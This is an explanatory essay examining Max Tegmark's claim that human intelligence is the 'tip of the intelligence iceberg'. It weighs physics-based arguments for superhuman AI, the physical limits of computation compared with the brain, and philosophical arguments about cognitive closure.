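# Could machines more intelligent than humans solve scientific mysteries that humans cannot? The "tip of the intelligence iceberg" claim

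## What the claim says and where it comes from

In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark used the phrase "tip of the intelligence iceberg" for the idea that all the intelligence anyone has seen so far, including human intelligence, is a small part of what nature allows. The idea raises the question of whether machines more intelligent than humans, if people can build them, could solve scientific mysteries that humans cannot. Tegmark starts from physics. A brain is matter that processes information, and no known law of nature makes brains the best matter for the job. Showing that a machine could therefore settle open questions in science takes more argument than it may seem, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

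### Tegmark's statement

Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the phrase in an interview with Massive about his new book *Life 3.0*, titled *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*. The interviewer, Nadja Oertelt, asked how a physicist would describe intelligence in general. He called it a kind of information processing that elementary particles perform as they move around, and added that no law of physics stops us from building machines more intelligent than we are "in all ways". He then said, "This suggests to me that we've only seen the tip of the intelligence iceberg".

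Tegmark worded the claim more cautiously than the iceberg image implies. He wrote "suggests to me", which presents the iceberg as his own inference, one that physics prompts but does not prove. "We've seen" covers every intelligence observed so far, so the tip includes Einstein as well as the chess programs. He made no claim in that sentence about how advanced AI was. He made the remark about the laws of physics more than once, and MIT News lists a Guardian interview in which he used almost the same words.

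Tegmark defines intelligence as "the ability to accomplish complex goals". This definition covers what a system gets done, not whether it understands or feels anything. He treats intelligence as having many dimensions, such as multiplying numbers, remembering things, driving cars and empathy, and rejects a single measure like IQ. A pocket calculator is better than every human at multiplication and worse at nearly everything else, so it can't sensibly be ranked above or below a person. The phrase "in all ways" avoids this problem because it means the machine must be better on every dimension. Writers on AI use *superintelligence* for a stronger condition, in which a system far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set a higher bar than most, defining a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent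 human as that human is above a mouse.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Three years before the interview, Tegmark made the same argument with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent on 1 May 2014. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than the ones in human brains. They introduced this point with the broader claim that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which does not follow, because the laws of nature could allow intelligence above the human level and still limit it to a little above that level. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the argument, grants that physics sets limits somewhere.

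Hawking and colleagues also predicted that self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri would probably seem minor compared with what the coming decades would bring. They wrote that one could imagine AI "out-inventing human researchers", and they credited the statistician I. J. Good with the idea that intelligent machines might go on to improve their own design.

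In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. His better-known text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which Chalmers and others date to 1965, begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design still better machines, and would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers ends the quotation there, but a blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, includes the rest of Good's sentence, which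 adds the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The claim's lineage goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites his *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) and Good's paper as early sources for the idea that AI systems would one day design ever-better successors. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, co-wrote the 2026 paper.

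Good's idea and Tegmark's are easy to confuse. Good described a process in which machines build better machines. Tegmark's iceberg represents the range of kinds of intelligence that could exist, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever built a computer. Tegmark mentions Good's process later in the interview, but with the condition "If that ever happens".

### The argument in six steps

An interview is not the place for numbered premises, and Tegmark gave none. Here is the reasoning at full length, with the conclusions that he and others draw from it:

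1. Intelligence is information processing by matter.
2. No physical law forbids matter that does this processing better than human brains do.
3. So machines more intelligent than humans are physically possible.
4. The intelligence seen so far is a small part of what is possible.
5. Machines with much more intelligence could solve problems that humans cannot.
6. Today's AI is an early stage on the way to such machines.

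Steps 1 to 3 are the argument from physics. Step 4 is the iceberg claim.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Something is *physically possible* if the laws of nature do not forbid it. If intelligence is something that matter does, and no law forbids matter from doing it better than brains do, then better intelligence is physically possible by definition. But this is a weak conclusion, because something can be physically possible without being likely, near, or feasible with any technology humans will ever have. No law of physics forbids a city on Pluto, for example. Chalmers considers the view that minds more intelligent than ours could exist but that humans could not create intelligence above the human level. He finds this implausible, but the laws of physics do not rule it out.

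Anyone who rejects the argument from physics must therefore reject one of its premises. *Substrate-Independence* (Tegmark, 2017), a short essay built on an analogy with sound, gives the fullest defence of the premise that intelligence is information processing by matter. A physicist can calculate how sound fades, bends and echoes without knowing what air is made of, because the only property of air in the equation is the wave speed. Computation is similarly independent of its material. Turing proved that many different designs of computer are universal, meaning that they can all carry out the same computations, and for decades engineers have upgraded hardware without changing the software. The material must still allow some building block, such as a logic gate or a connected neuron, but it need not be alive. Tegmark is arguing only about what can exist, and he concedes that nobody yet understands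 intelligence well enough to build a machine with all human abilities.

Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014), in *what is superintelligence?*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. The brain turns a pattern of incoming nerve signals into a pattern of outgoing ones, which is computation. On a widely accepted theory, physics is Turing-computable, so an idealised computer could simulate whatever happens in a given region of space, including one that contains a brain.

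Chalmers collects the standard objections. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove, that human minds outdo any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus denied that a computational machine could ever emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block allowed that a machine might copy all our behaviour, but said it might still have no mind. Chalmers thinks all of these objections fail, but his replies here are more modest. The argument doesn't require the machine to be an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, builders could in principle use those processes too. Searle and Block's objection doesn't apply if intelligence means what a system can do, which is already Tegmark's definition.

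One objection remains, which is that something non-physical steers human behaviour and no artefact could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not call the matter settled. A test would come from neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Finding a human ability that no physical process in the brain can account for would refute the premise.

Step 2 is a question for physics and biology. Physics limits computation, so the question is how far the brain is from those limits. Chalmers remarks that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey add that evolution selected brains for reproductive success, not just intelligence, and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal, a constraint that doesn't apply to a data centre. These are good reasons to expect that greater-than-human intelligence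 is possible, but they don't establish how much greater it could be.

### How much more, and when

People who repeat the iceberg line may mean that more intelligence than ours is possible, that much more is possible, or that much more is coming. The argument from physics supports only the first claim. If the best mind nature allows were a tenth better than the best human mind, Steps 1 to 3 would all be true, but the iceberg image would be misleading. It implies a small visible part and a large hidden one, and the premises don't establish that proportion. They also don't establish when, or whether, anyone will build minds above ours, even if an enormous range of them is possible.

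Tegmark has at times made a much stronger claim than the cautious version. In a later Guardian interview quoted by MIT News, he said that if people manage to build superintelligence and keep it under control, the main limit on what humanity can do could soon be physics instead of "our own stupidity". This assumes that machines could soon reach the limits set by physics.

Arguing that a machine would be much more intelligent than humans, and not just more intelligent, requires a scale. Chalmers points out that the choice of scale can decide the answer. A machine that scores a thousand times the human value on one scale scores only three points higher on a base-ten logarithmic version of it, though both scales rank the machine above the human. He replies that only scales that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence should count, but our intuitions come from comparing people and animals, and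 may not apply to anything more intelligent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put a version of this problem to the psychologist Steven Pinker on behalf of the blogger Sarah Constantin. Pinker accepts *g*, the statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on intelligence tests. Constantin asked whether it was so unreasonable to suppose that *g* would still mean something well beyond the highest human value. If *g* has no meaning there, "far more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning as a single quantity.

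Chalmers prefers to avoid this problem by comparing particular capacities. That makes the comparison meaningful, but the room above human performance then varies greatly from one capacity to another. There is vast room in arithmetic but none in noughts and crosses, which a careful child already plays perfectly. The theory of computation and the record of tasks at which machines have overtaken people can show how much room a given task leaves, and physics can bound the total. Nobody knows in advance how much room there is in scientific discovery, the capacity that matters most here.

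Step 5 is ambiguous because "cannot" has two meanings. It can refer to problems that people have so far failed to solve, as in Tegmark's hope, in the Science Friday radio segment *What would an AI-influenced society look like in 10,000 years?*, that we could solve the terrible problems "that we're stumped by today". It can also refer to problems that people could never solve because human minds are inherently unable to form the concepts required, a condition philosophers call *cognitive closure*. If a machine settles an open mathematical problem, that is evidence about the first kind of problem but little evidence about the second, since human mathematicians might have settled it in another fifty years.

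Even the modest meaning needs premises that do not follow from physics. Chalmers separates the capacity that improves itself, such as programming skill, from the capacities people want, such as scientific skill. Better programming brings better science only if the two skills are correlated. He thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness, but leaves the strength of the correlation open. Other obstacles do not depend on the solver's intelligence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. Some classes of yes-or-no questions are also *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly. Solved problems, laboratory results and the theory of computation are therefore all relevant to step 5, and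 they may support different conclusions.

The argument from physics does little to establish whether today's AI is an early stage, since people who could all accept steps 1 to 3 have predicted different dates for what comes next. Chalmers lists several of these predictions by believers. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky a runaway improvement by 2021 (an estimate he later dropped), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. Tegmark declined to give a date in 2017. He said that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, might very well be right that general AI was a long way off.

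"Early stage" also implies that later systems will develop from present ones. Airships came before jets but were not an early stage of them. Chalmers makes this point using the term "extendible" for methods that yield more intelligent systems when people improve them. Machine learning looks extendible, since better learning algorithms should produce better learners. Copying a human brain in ever finer detail does not look extendible, because past a certain point it just produces the same brain. People must also keep developing these systems, and Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a decision to stop, by us or by the machines.

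Finally, the gains must not shrink too much from one generation to the next. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence allows a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and the total never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, for the returns to research effort once AI does all the work of AI research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI, but these are substantially uncertain and cover only AI research. They also note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up a constant rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

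## What physics allows: the limits of computation and the human brain

The argument from physics is that no law stops matter from processing information better than a human brain does. Physicists have spent more than sixty years working out how much processing a given amount of matter can do, so this part of the argument can be quantified. They have found limits on the minimum heat a computer must give off and on its maximum speed and memory. The brain is very far from these limits, though describing what the gap consists of takes some care.

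### Heat, speed and memory

An AND gate, one of the basic parts of a computer, takes in two bits (each a 0 or a 1) and puts out a 1 only if both are 1. When it puts out a 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. The microscopic laws of physics don't lose information, because under them different starting states lead to different end states. The information missing from the output must therefore go into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

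In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer put the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. In the preprint *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) estimate that a modern 5-nanometre transistor loses about 10^-16 joules in one irreversible operation, more than 30,000 times Landauer's minimum.

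The minimum applies only to erasing information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information and need not give off any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation in reversible steps like this. But real machines make errors, and to correct an error a machine has to erase a random bit, which gives off at least the minimum heat. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the number of fresh bits needed for error correction grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however low the error rate. Reversible computing can therefore greatly reduce the heat but can't eliminate it.

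A computer's maximum speed depends on its energy. To flip a bit, a physical system must move between two states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least h/4E seconds, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy. That allows at most 4E/h flips a second. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states, instead of alternating between two, can manage only half this rate. At that lower rate, adding one joule to a computer can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. Here E is energy that the computer holds, whereas Landauer's kT ln 2 is energy that it loses.

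No warm system quite reaches the Margolus–Levitin limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system with some chance of being in each of its possible states always falls short.

In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on memory by imagining an object set down at the edge of a black hole with as little energy as possible. The object's entropy S, a measure of how many microscopic states it could be in, vanishes from view, and the hole grows slightly. Total entropy would then fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics, unless S was small enough. Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work?* states this condition as S ≤ 2πER/ħc, where E is the object's total energy including its mass, R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it and c is the speed of light. Dividing S by ln 2 gives the number of bits the object can store.

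For a one-kilogram ball with a volume of one litre, the formula gives about 10^42 bits. Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, concedes that the bound is too loose to help anyone planning a computer memory. It also may not cover every kind of information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the general reading "folklore rather than established fact". In the communication channel they study, ordinary bits obey the bound, but it applies to an exotic quantum resource called the zero-bit only when both the sender and the receiver have limited space and energy.

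### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates the maximum speed that physics allows for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The limit is 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the computer's total energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By E = mc², one kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The computer's design doesn't change this total, because splitting the same energy among a thousand times as many logic gates makes each gate run a thousand times more slowly.

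Lloyd estimated the laptop's memory by working out how many states the same energy could take up as radiation in a litre of space, rather than by using Bekenstein's loose bound. He got about 2 × 10^31 bits. To use all of them, the laptop would have to turn its whole mass into energy, at a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion and remarks that packaging issues alone probably rule it out.

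Errors also limit the machine, because it can only get rid of faulty bits by radiating them from its surface. To avoid overheating, it must make fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about what the Sun produces. Lloyd also considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole, which would have the same speed but far less memory, and would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. He and Reilly now think error correction looks physically intractable even in a very small black hole.

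Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons flip each bit about 10^15 times a second, the kilogram can perform 10^40 operations a second without exploding. Lloyd points out that input and output would still be a problem, since reading a memory of 10^23 bits one at a time, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years. Heat would be a problem too. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit means the machine would release at least about 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Only an almost perfectly reversible machine could get near this speed, and nobody knows how to build one.

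The larger figure, 5.4 × 10^50, is also a less firm limit than it looks. Lloyd's calculation treats every operation as a complete move from one distinguishable state to another. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a theoretical quantum computer for which this isn't true. The state of its internal clock is spread like a broad wave over about as many steps as the program has, rather than being at one definite step. As the wave moves, it overlaps heavily with its own position a moment earlier, so the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states whether the program has a thousand operations or a billion.

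The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, but the number of operations per second per joule can grow without limit. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit requires further assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel. A review of the field, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), makes the same point. This doesn't weaken the argument from physics, which requires only that machines can compute more than the brain does. But Lloyd's number shouldn't be treated as a definitive limit on what a kilogram of matter can do.

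### How much the brain computes

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature (310 kelvin), Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so the brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, if it used all its energy for this and wasted none. The true number must be lower, since neurons also need energy to stay alive, but nobody knows by how much.

Other estimates use different measures. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith asked how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain at its tasks. He thought 10^15 floating-point operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step, such as multiplying two long numbers, and involves a great many bit erasures on an ordinary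 chip. Carlsmith's figures are also for a machine that could do the brain's tasks, and do not directly measure what neurons do.

Reilly and Lloyd treat each chemical bond that a living cell makes or breaks as an operation. They estimate that a human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 of these a second, about as many as the logical operations that all the world's electronic computers perform. Under this definition, chemical activity in any organ, including the liver, is computation.

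| What the figure counts | Number per second |
|---|---|
| Floating-point operations that would probably match the brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | 10^15 |
| Chemical bonds made or broken in a human body (Reilly and Lloyd) | 10^20 to 10^22 |
| Bit erasures that 20 watts could pay for at body temperature | 7 × 10^21 |
| Logical operations in a kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^40 |
| Logical operations in the ultimate laptop (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^50 |

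The ratio between two rows of this table is an estimate of relative computing power, not intelligence, and it can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. But the gap between the brain's rows and Lloyd's is so wide that a millionfold error would not close it.

A fairer comparison uses the same unit for brains and machines. Suppose a data centre draws one gigawatt and uses the transistors that Reilly and Lloyd describe. If all the power went into logic and none into memory, wiring or cooling, it could carry out 10^25 irreversible operations a second. That is over a thousand times the brain's Landauer ceiling, even though the hardware is 30,000 times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows. The brain's ceiling would not apply if neurons computed reversibly, but warm, noisy cells are unlikely to do so. Step 2 therefore doesn't depend on exotic future technology for raw processing.

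The brain is still more energy-efficient than AI. Reilly and Lloyd say that training a large language model takes megawatts, while a brain achieves comparable performance on 20 watts, a difference of about 100,000 times. They infer that AI will need new kinds of hardware, closer to biochemistry than to digital logic. The comparison is rough because it sets the power used to train a model against the power used to run a brain, and because many people can use the same trained model at once. Low efficiency also makes a machine expensive but doesn't make it impossible.

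### Why brains may be close to their own limit

If physics allows so much more intelligence than the human brain has, why hasn't evolution produced more of it? The science writer Douglas Fox offers an answer in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) by considering what would happen if evolution could get past the limit that the birth canal sets on skull size.

A bigger brain uses more energy. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories the body burns at rest (65 per cent in a newborn). Communication between cells accounts for 80 per cent of the energy used in the cortex. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Fox's 2015 update in Scientific American, adds the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's explanation of how humans get enough energy. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and must spend up to eight hours a day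 foraging. Humans have 86 billion neurons, and she thinks they could get enough calories to support them only because they learned to cook.

A bigger brain is also slower, because signals have further to travel along the axons, the long fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40 per cent. As brains grow from species to species, the volume of axons also increases faster than the volume of the cells that do the computing. If the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain grew in proportion to the rest of the brain, it would push the halves so far apart that the gain would disappear.

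Making neurons smaller makes their signals noisier. Neurons produce signals with ion channels, protein valves that heat alone can open or shut. Having many channels makes a neuron less likely to fire by accident, but a thinner axon has room for fewer of them. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. Laughlin concludes that the axons of the cortex are close to the physical limit, though for brain function as a whole he expects diminishing returns rather than an absolute limit like the speed of light.

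Few of these constraints carry over to machines. A computer does not have to fit inside a skull or get its energy from food, and its owner can buy more electricity. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at roughly 100 metres a second, while light travels three million times faster. Noise does affect transistors, and Fox warned that they would become erratic at about 10 nanometres, when a single boron atom more or less would matter. Chips with "5-nanometre" transistors are now common, but the names of chip generations no longer match any measured width, so Fox may have been right about the size. Engineers kept improving chips by changing the design, as he said they might, whereas evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old.

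Machines are still constrained by wiring and signal speed. In Lloyd's ultimate laptop, each bit would flip about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine. The laptop would therefore behave less like one fast thinker than like a vast number of separate thinkers that rarely communicate. That suits problems that split into many independent parts, but it doesn't help much when each step has to wait for the one before.

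### Denying that brains compute

All of these comparisons assume step 1, that intelligence is information processing by matter. The best-known scientific challenge to this comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable by those rules. Penrose argued that a human mathematician who understands the rules can still see that the statement is true, so the mathematician must be doing something other than following them. Since the same goes for any other such set of rules, he concluded that human understanding can't be an algorithm. He proposed that it depends instead on a quantum process, linked to gravity, that no computer could imitate.

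The usual reply is that the mathematician can see the statement is true only by assuming the rules are consistent. That assumption is safe for simple rules. But nobody could check it for rules as complicated as those that govern a human brain, and it may well be false, since people often hold inconsistent beliefs. A machine can also reason that if its rules are consistent, the statement is true. Penrose has not shown that people can do more than this.

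Even if he is right, thinking is still a physical process, and Chalmers's reply that builders could use the same quantum process still holds. But if thinking depends on something other than bits and logic gates, then counting them no longer measures the resource that matters, and we can infer little about minds from Lloyd's 10^40.

Dualists who think a non-physical mind steers the body must also reject step 1, and no calculation about computers will change their view. Other dualists, who think the mind has no effect on behaviour, can accept step 1 on Tegmark's definition of intelligence.

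Tegmark has also answered the sceptics with a parody. On 1 April 2017, he, Snyder-Beattie and seven others released *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which claims to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Its seven arguments are familiar objections to superhuman AI with "large" in place of "intelligent". For example, it argues that engineers can't build anything larger than a human because biologists don't fully understand how people grow, and that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight or volume. It also argues that a machine and a human together are always larger than the machine alone. The last argument combines quantum measurement, Gödel's theorem and some irrelevant equations, and leaves out the remaining details as too technical.

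The parody works against anyone who infers directly from "we don't understand intelligence" or "intelligence has no single measure" that machines can't exceed ours. The same inferences fail for size, so they are not valid in general. But the analogy gives no positive reason to believe that something could be more intelligent than a person in all ways, because nobody has seen such a thing, whereas everyone has seen things larger than a person. The Gödel joke mocks the ideas Penrose uses without showing where his reasoning goes wrong. The seven arguments also leave out the strongest objection to the iceberg claim, which is that intelligence might have a limit slightly above the human level.

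### What more computation could buy

More computation could at least make thinking faster. If the brain's work is information processing, a machine could in principle do the same work faster, and at a million times human speed it would get through a century of thought in under an hour. The speed of light would allow this in a machine the size of a brain, but heat is a harder problem. If the machine used as much energy per step as the brain does, it would draw 20 megawatts, and no one could cool an object the size of a head at that power. Its builders would have to use less energy per step, or spread the machine out and accept longer signal delays.

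The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that speed helps so much. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), he adapts a line from Vernor Vinge, saying that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game. He adds that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, was too slow for live speech recognition, and that speeding it up would fix that. But this example works only because somebody has written the speech-recognition software, and the dog has no equivalent for chess. A sped-up physicist starts with a physicist's abilities, so Walsh's example doesn't show that the extra speed would be useless, but it is an objection to assuming that the physicist could think of everything a different kind of mind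 could.

Walsh expects machines to surpass humans, and in 2016 he put this 30 or 40 years away. He was arguing against the idea that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, but one of his points also applies to the iceberg claim. Intelligence, he says, is a complex phenomenon and may have limits that arise from its complexity and are not found in the laws of physics. He sees no reason to think either that humans are close to such a limit or that it must be far above us. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that humans can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on how group size increases with brain size among primates.

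Yampolskiy agrees that intelligence has limits, but says they may be too far away to matter in practice. Neither he nor Walsh gives evidence of how far away they are. Walsh's example is weak because, if the number of relationships depends on brain size, a larger brain would raise the limit. To support his case, he would need a limit that doesn't rise as the hardware grows. Mathematicians have proved that such limits exist, and the undecidable problems he also mentions are an example, but these limits apply to humans as well and don't show how close humans are to them.

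They also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh, like Chalmers, points out that if each improvement is half the size of the last, the total improvement is limited. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. The mathematics is correct, but the total grows very slowly, passing 10 only after more than 12,000 terms and 20 only after more than 270 million. A machine that improved this way would have no upper limit, but it would eventually appear to have stopped improving.

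A physical theory of intelligence might show how much ability a given amount of computation can provide. In one recent attempt, the preprint *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026), Peter Fagan of the University of Edinburgh defines intelligence as the goal-directed work that a system brings about for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. The work includes later effects, so flipping one bit that sets off a large automated process counts for a lot, but anything that would have happened anyway is excluded. The definition applies equally to neurons and silicon, which suits the argument from physics. But it measures efficiency, while Tegmark's definition is about ability, so a system that cannot solve a hard problem might score higher than one that can. The preprint also tries to derive quantum measurement and Einstein's equations of gravity from the same principles,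 so it needs much more support before anyone can rely on it.

Without such a theory, we know the size of the gap only in units of computation. Lloyd's 10^40 operations in ordinary matter are about sixty doublings above the brain's 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or forty if the difference in units accounts for a factor of a million. If every doubling of computation doubled what a mind could do, human intelligence would be the tiny tip of a very large iceberg. If every doubling added one per cent of the human level, all sixty would take a machine to only 1.6 times that level. The results of Landauer, Margolus, Levitin, Bekenstein and Lloyd are compatible with both possibilities, and only evidence about what minds and machines do with extra computation can distinguish between them.

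## Whether some ideas lie beyond human minds

If extra computation is to solve mysteries that humans cannot, it matters what is stopping the humans. "Cannot" has at least three senses here.

The weakest sense of "cannot" is "not yet". Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in about 1637, and nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s, but it was never beyond human ability. A stronger sense is "not with the time and people available". In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 decimal places, and only the first 527 were right. Computers have since calculated trillions of digits. A person who knows the method could in principle do the same by hand, but would die long before finishing.

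In the strongest sense, "cannot" means that humans could not solve a mystery even in principle, no matter how much time or how many people they had. This is called cognitive closure, and philosophers disagree about whether humans are subject to it. A machine could solve a mystery that humans cannot solve in this sense only if the answer were beyond human minds but within the machine's reach.

### The case for permanent mysteries

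The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also stop it growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. He says that no amount of training will get a rat through a maze that requires turning right at every prime number, because the rat doesn't have the concept of a prime. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a published conversation between the two linguists, Chomsky asks whether humans are "some kind of angels" who should be exempt from such limits.

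Chomsky thinks a mystery is always a mystery for a particular species. He accepts that a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we can't solve them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that every finite mind, evolved or not, has a built-in structure that limits what it can think. If he was right, machines have mysteries of their own, and they can solve ours only if their limits differ from ours.

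In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. His example is an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never think of atoms, so it could never explain anything that depends on them. But it could still notice that there was something to explain, and it would find the physical world permanently baffling.

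McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but argues that we have no way to discover it. Through introspection, we learn about our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. When we observe the brain, we find objects and processes in space, and he thinks nothing spatial could let us understand the link. Scientists can infer things they don't observe, as they did with molecules. But in his view they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and explaining the brain's physical behaviour never requires them to infer the property that explains consciousness.

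That last step is the weakest, because McGinn considers introspection and observation one at a time. A scientist who asks why a certain pattern of brain activity comes with a certain experience uses both kinds of evidence, and the two together might lead to the missing concept even if neither could alone. McGinn also appeals to our deep bafflement about consciousness and the long history of failure to explain it, though he concedes that the failure is "scarcely conclusive".

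He separates problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that are unsolvable only for some kinds of mind, and he leaves open which this one is. Either way, he doesn't think more intelligence of the usual sort would help. He writes in a footnote that our descendants will still fail to solve the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, if they form their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve it might have to think about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers. On this view, a machine that learned from cameras and human writing could be far more intelligent than us and still be unable to solve the problem.

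### Whether the comparison with animals holds

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, agree that brains have limits but deny that this limits science, because people rarely do science with their brains alone. Climate scientists use mathematics and computers to model the climate, which nobody could do in their head. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Writing, instruments, mathematics and other people all extend what a person can think, and Boudry and colleagues argue that we can go on combining and adding to these tools indefinitely.

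Boudry and colleagues also distinguish representing something from grasping it. Mathematicians can work out the number of faces, edges and corners of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but they probably can't picture one. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, but physicists still struggle to make sense of it. Boudry and colleagues object that McGinn's evidence, such as the feeling that one's head is spinning, is about grasping, but he concludes that science will never find the theory at all.

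The same distinction weakens Chomsky's main historical example. Galileo and his successors thought a theory was intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that touch each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. Chomsky concludes that scientists then gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. But Newton's theory still explained the orbits of the planets. Einstein later replaced action at a distance with curved space-time, which is no easier to picture. If this was a limit of the human mind, science was still able to progress far beyond it.

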